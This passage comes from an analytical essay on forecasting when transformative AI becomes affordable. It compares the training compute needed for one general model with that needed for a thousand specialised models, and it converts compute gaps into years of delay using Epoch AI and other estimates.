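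On one view, learning to predict what comes next takes nearly all the training compute. It teaches the model concepts that it can use in many other skills, so those skills need very little extra training. This is the base-plus-additions rule applied within one model.

Another view is that a fixed share of the training examples, perhaps 1% or 10%, has to be long, especially those that teach the model to learn complicated new skills. The part of training that uses the most compute then determines the forecast, as it does when only the largest run is counted.

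The third view is that the number of examples falls steadily as the horizon gets longer, because skills learned on short tasks partly carry over to longer ones. In this view, each timescale in turn, starting with the shortest, gets a fixed share of the remaining data. If that share is 80%, the average horizon is 15 minutes.

Even with that 15-minute average, examples lasting 32 years account for more than half of the training time, though only about one example in two million is that long. With a share of 90%, every timescale contributes about equally to the training time, and the average is nine seconds. Short examples account for most of the training time only if the number of examples falls more than tenfold each time the horizon grows tenfold.

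Among specialists, too, models that each use little compute account for most of the total only if the number of models falls faster than the compute per model rises. In the coverage example, the number of models falls about tenfold at each step while the compute per model rises a hundredfold, so the group with the most compute per model accounts for most of the total.

Cotra at first favoured the view that long horizons dominate, but ended up very uncertain. She found that different intuitions about this question explained much of the disagreement about when transformative AI would arrive. Another estimate in the report, based on the amount of information in the human genome, can be read as a guess at how much has to be learned over long horizons. Its median is about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, around 30,000 times less than the estimate in which every example is long.

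Cotra's formula differs from training specialists in that every example trains the same brain-sized model, including the examples that last for years. With separate models, the one that learns from long examples could be smaller. A model a tenth of the size needs about a sixty-third as much compute by that formula, so using one could save a lot of compute if a small model can learn the long-term skills at all.

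### Two budgets

Two different budgets limit a set of models. One developer has to be able to afford the largest run, and the whole industry has to be able to afford all the runs together. The date is therefore the later of two dates:

- when one developer can afford the largest run
- when the industry can afford the sum.

Suppose one developer can now use 5 × 10^26 FLOP for a training run, about the estimated training compute of Grok-3, and the whole industry can use five times that for a year's final training runs. Suppose also that both amounts grow by a factor of 10.7 a year in effective compute, the rate used in the corrected forecasts of Cotra and Davidson.

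| Set of 1,000 models | Sum (FLOP) | Wait for one developer | Wait for the industry | Wait for the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP each | 10^27 | None | None | None |
| 10^26 FLOP each | 10^29 | None | 1.6 years | 1.6 years |
| One of 10^29, the others 10^24 each | 10^29 | 2.2 years | 1.6 years | 2.2 years |

The last two sets need almost the same total compute but become possible to train at different times. Because the industry's budget is five times one developer's, it delays a set longer than the developer's budget does only when the set's total compute is more than five times that of its largest run. That would be true of models that each need the same compute, but usually not of 100 models whose compute spans two orders of magnitude.

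The ratio of five is based on how developers have divided their training in the past, which they could change. Total computing capacity gives a somewhat higher ratio. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which would make the world's total seven to ten times OpenAI's share. The five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta) probably had less than half of the total together.

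The rest of that compute matters more for specialised models than for a single large one. Some of it already runs models for biology, robotics and product recommendations. A bank or a drug company could train a specialised model on its own share, even though that share would be too small to train a very large general model.

This advantage may not last. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two leading developers together start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and these growth rates continue. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. One developer's compute would then be close to the whole industry's, and the total compute needed across a set of models would be the main limit in more cases.

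When compute triples each year, building up a set of specialists over many years gives the industry at most one and a half times this year's compute budget, because all the previous years together supplied only half as much as this year. The older compute is also less useful than the same amount today, because algorithms have improved since.

A single large run is also limited by time. According to Epoch AI, training for longer than about nine months is uneconomic, and frontier models were on course to reach that length around 2027. Longer training has provided about a third of the growth in compute per run since 2018. Once runs reach the nine-month limit, a developer that wants a larger one has to use more chips at once, whereas a thousand small runs can happen in parallel wherever chips are free.

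### What the world's chips could train

The world already has enough AI chips to train the thousand specialists at 10^24 FLOP each. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million Nvidia H100s, each of which can do about 10^15 FLOP per second. If they ran at a third of their maximum speed, they could do about 1.7 × 10^29 FLOP in a year. At that rate, all these chips together could train the specialists in just over two days.

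OpenAI alone, with the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, would need about three weeks. If it could spare only a tenth of its chips, it would need about seven months.

Nobody has transformed the economy with many specialised models, and nobody did so in 2020 with a thousand training runs of AlphaStar's size. Either the necessary models each take far more than 10^24 FLOP to train, or something other than compute is missing.

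Very large models are also becoming more common. In 2025, Epoch AI projected a median of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, with a plausible range of about 60 to 500. Kumar and Manning expected between 103 and 306 models to pass a regulatory threshold by the end of 2028.

The projection for 10^26 FLOP may be too high. Kaplan, in an article quoted by backslashN, puts most of the 2026 Claude models at or below that level, and many of them considerably below it. If he is right, each capable model would cost less to train than outsiders had assumed, which would make it easier to train many of them.

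### Experiments

Companies spend most of their development compute on things other than the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that published their spending when they went public.

| Company | Spending on compute for research and development | Share for final training runs |
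|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest goes to experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never release. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's experiments used more compute in 2024 than its final training runs and serving customers combined.

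These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers fix a failed job or wait for the next one. The estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai also depend on guesses about chip prices and efficiency.

If these companies are typical, including experiments would multiply the compute counted for a model by four to ten. A forecaster who counts experiments for a set of specialists has to count them for the single model too, or the comparison will unfairly favour the single model.

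The two routes differ in how much experimentation developers can share. If one team works out a good recipe and a thousand others follow it, most of the experiments only have to be run once. If the best methods for chemistry don't work for contract law, each field needs its own experiments. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders. MiniMax's figures fit this idea but Z.ai's don't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

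A single specialised model can account for much of a company's spending on final training runs. MiniMax's video model, Hailuo 02, probably cost about $18 million to train, or around 40% of the company's spending on final runs. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share for final runs would fall to about 12%, similar to those of the other two companies. Better figures may follow, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of compute as one of three things the public should be able to track.

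### Shared bases, retraining and use

Forecasters can easily count a shared base model more than once. In the example with a base of 10^26 FLOP, each specialist has 1.001 × 10^26 FLOP of training behind it, which is the right figure for judging what one specialist can do. But adding up that figure for all 1,000 specialists counts the base 1,000 times and gives about 10^29 FLOP, 500 times what the developers used.

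A forecast should list training runs rather than models and count each run once. In its projections, Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. Denain and Wu likewise count a base model's compute only once if a company releases both the base model and an adapted version.

Epoch AI's method doesn't count adapted versions of a model separately, so a thousand specialists made from one base would appear in its projections as a single model. Someone using these projections to look for a shift towards specialised models would miss most of the evidence.

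Models also go out of date. Suppose the developer replaces the base every year and retrains the specialists every six months. Training then takes 10^26 FLOP a year for the base and 2 × 10^26 for the specialists. If a fifth of the specialists' runs fail and have to start again, the specialists' compute rises to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP and the total to 3.5 × 10^26, compared with 2 × 10^26 for training everything once.

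Failed runs add a similar percentage to the average compute needed for one large model as for many small ones, but they are harder to plan for with a large model. If 200 of 1,000 small runs fail, the total compute used is close to what the developers expected, whereas the failure of a single 10^26 FLOP run may set a developer back by months.

Running the models also takes compute, and chips can't train models while they are serving customers. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for running models seemed to be growing much faster than capacity. Smaller models take less compute to run. At a third of their maximum speed, all the AI chips operating at the end of 2025 could run about half a million copies of Cotra's brain-sized model at human speed, or about 50 million copies of a model a hundredth of that size.

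Today's general models use much less compute than Cotra's hypothetical one, so the difference is smaller in practice. But if AI has to take over the work of hundreds of millions of people, the cost of running it could delay the change even after developers have trained every model they need.

### From compute to years

The formula for waiting time also gives the delay between meeting two compute requirements, which is the logarithm of their ratio divided by the logarithm of yearly growth. The forecaster therefore doesn't need to know either requirement exactly. The growth rate is harder to pin down. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, better algorithms alone close a tenfold gap in about 1.3 years.

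Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models, where each family shares a training recipe and its models differ mainly in compute. On average, ability rose by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by one. Models at the frontier also improved by 0.297 units a year beyond what their extra compute could explain. That yearly improvement equals the gain from using about six times more compute (0.297 / 0.168 ≈ 1.77, and e^1.77 ≈ 6).

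The estimate is very uncertain, with results for the three families ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold improvement. At fifty times a year, a tenfold gap would close in seven months. At three times a year, the rate behind the corrected versions of the older forecasts, the gap would take 2.1 years to close.

Ho and colleagues also assume that algorithms improve equally fast for small and large training runs, though they didn't have the data to test this. If new methods help mainly large runs, the sixfold figure will be too high for specialised models. The benchmarks mostly cover language, mathematics and code, so protein and weather models may improve at quite different rates.

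Compute budgets also grow. The table compares the sixfold rate with two rates that include 3.6-fold yearly growth in the compute used for the largest runs.

| Ratio of requirements | Sixfold efficiency, fixed compute | Threefold efficiency, growing compute | Sixfold efficiency, growing compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 years | 1.0 years | 0.7 years |
| 100 | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |
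| 1,000 | 3.9 years | 2.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 10^7 | 9.0 years | 6.8 years | 5.2 years |
| 10^22 | 28 years | 21 years | 16 years |

If 1,000 specialised models each need the same amount of training compute, counting their total instead of the largest single run raises the compute requirement by a factor of 1,000, which shifts the forecast by about two to four years. The factor falls to two or three when the models need very unequal amounts of compute, and the forecast then shifts by less than a year.

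The last row allows a comparison with Cotra's forecast, whose estimates of training compute span about 22 orders of magnitude, as Cotra told Filan. That range includes extreme possibilities at both ends and describes how unsure Cotra was. Using the wrong aggregation rule shifts the whole range in one direction, so even a factor of 1,000 matters, though it is small compared with the width of the range. A forecaster could be right about all the uncertainties and still give a median date three years too early because of the rule.

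### Earlier or later than a single model?

A single general model is one of the sets allowed under the fourth rule. The minimum compute across all the allowed sets therefore can't exceed the minimum for a general model that would be enough alone. If developers are free to use either, the possibility of specialised models can bring forward the date when they can afford transformative AI, but can't delay it.

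How much specialisation brings the forecast date forward depends mostly on the hardest work. Suppose the economy needs 1,000 specialists, each a hundredth of the size of the brain-sized model in Cotra's forecast. With a horizon of 32 seconds and 2020 algorithms, each specialist needs about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, so all 1,000 need 5 × 10^31. One brain-sized model with the same horizon needs 2 × 10^32, four times as much. At sixfold yearly gains, the specialists would be affordable about nine months earlier.

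If one of the specialists has to plan over long periods and needs a horizon of a year, it alone would need about 5 × 10^34 FLOP, a thousand times as much as all the others together. A brain-sized model with a one-year horizon would need about 2 × 10^38 FLOP, so the set would still need 4,000 times less compute and would be affordable more than four and a half years earlier. But if the planner has to be brain-sized, nearly all of that reduction disappears. The same would happen if the specialists needed a base model or orchestrator that took as much compute as a brain-sized planner.

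Specialised models would therefore bring the date forward most if a small model can do the long-term work, or if people can keep doing it. The date would also come sooner if only a narrow field such as AI research has to be automated first, since the set of models could then leave out most of the work that needs the most training compute.

The date could still be later than a one-model forecast suggests, for two reasons that the compute comparison leaves out. First, developers may not choose the set of models that takes the least compute. Companies that keep their models secret might each train their own version of the core that the specialised models share, and if that core is large, this can take several times as much compute as one general model. Second, the single model in the forecast might not be enough. If it lacked data on proteins or factory work, developers would have to collect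 that data and then train specialists as well.

Transformative AI arrives when the first route succeeds, so a forecaster who doesn't know which route will work should estimate the chance that at least one succeeds by a given date, rather than average the routes' expected dates. If each of two independent routes had a 50% chance of being affordable by 2035, the chance that at least one would be is 75%. But the routes depend on the same chips and many of the same algorithms, so they would tend to be early or late together, and the chance would be between 50% and 75%.
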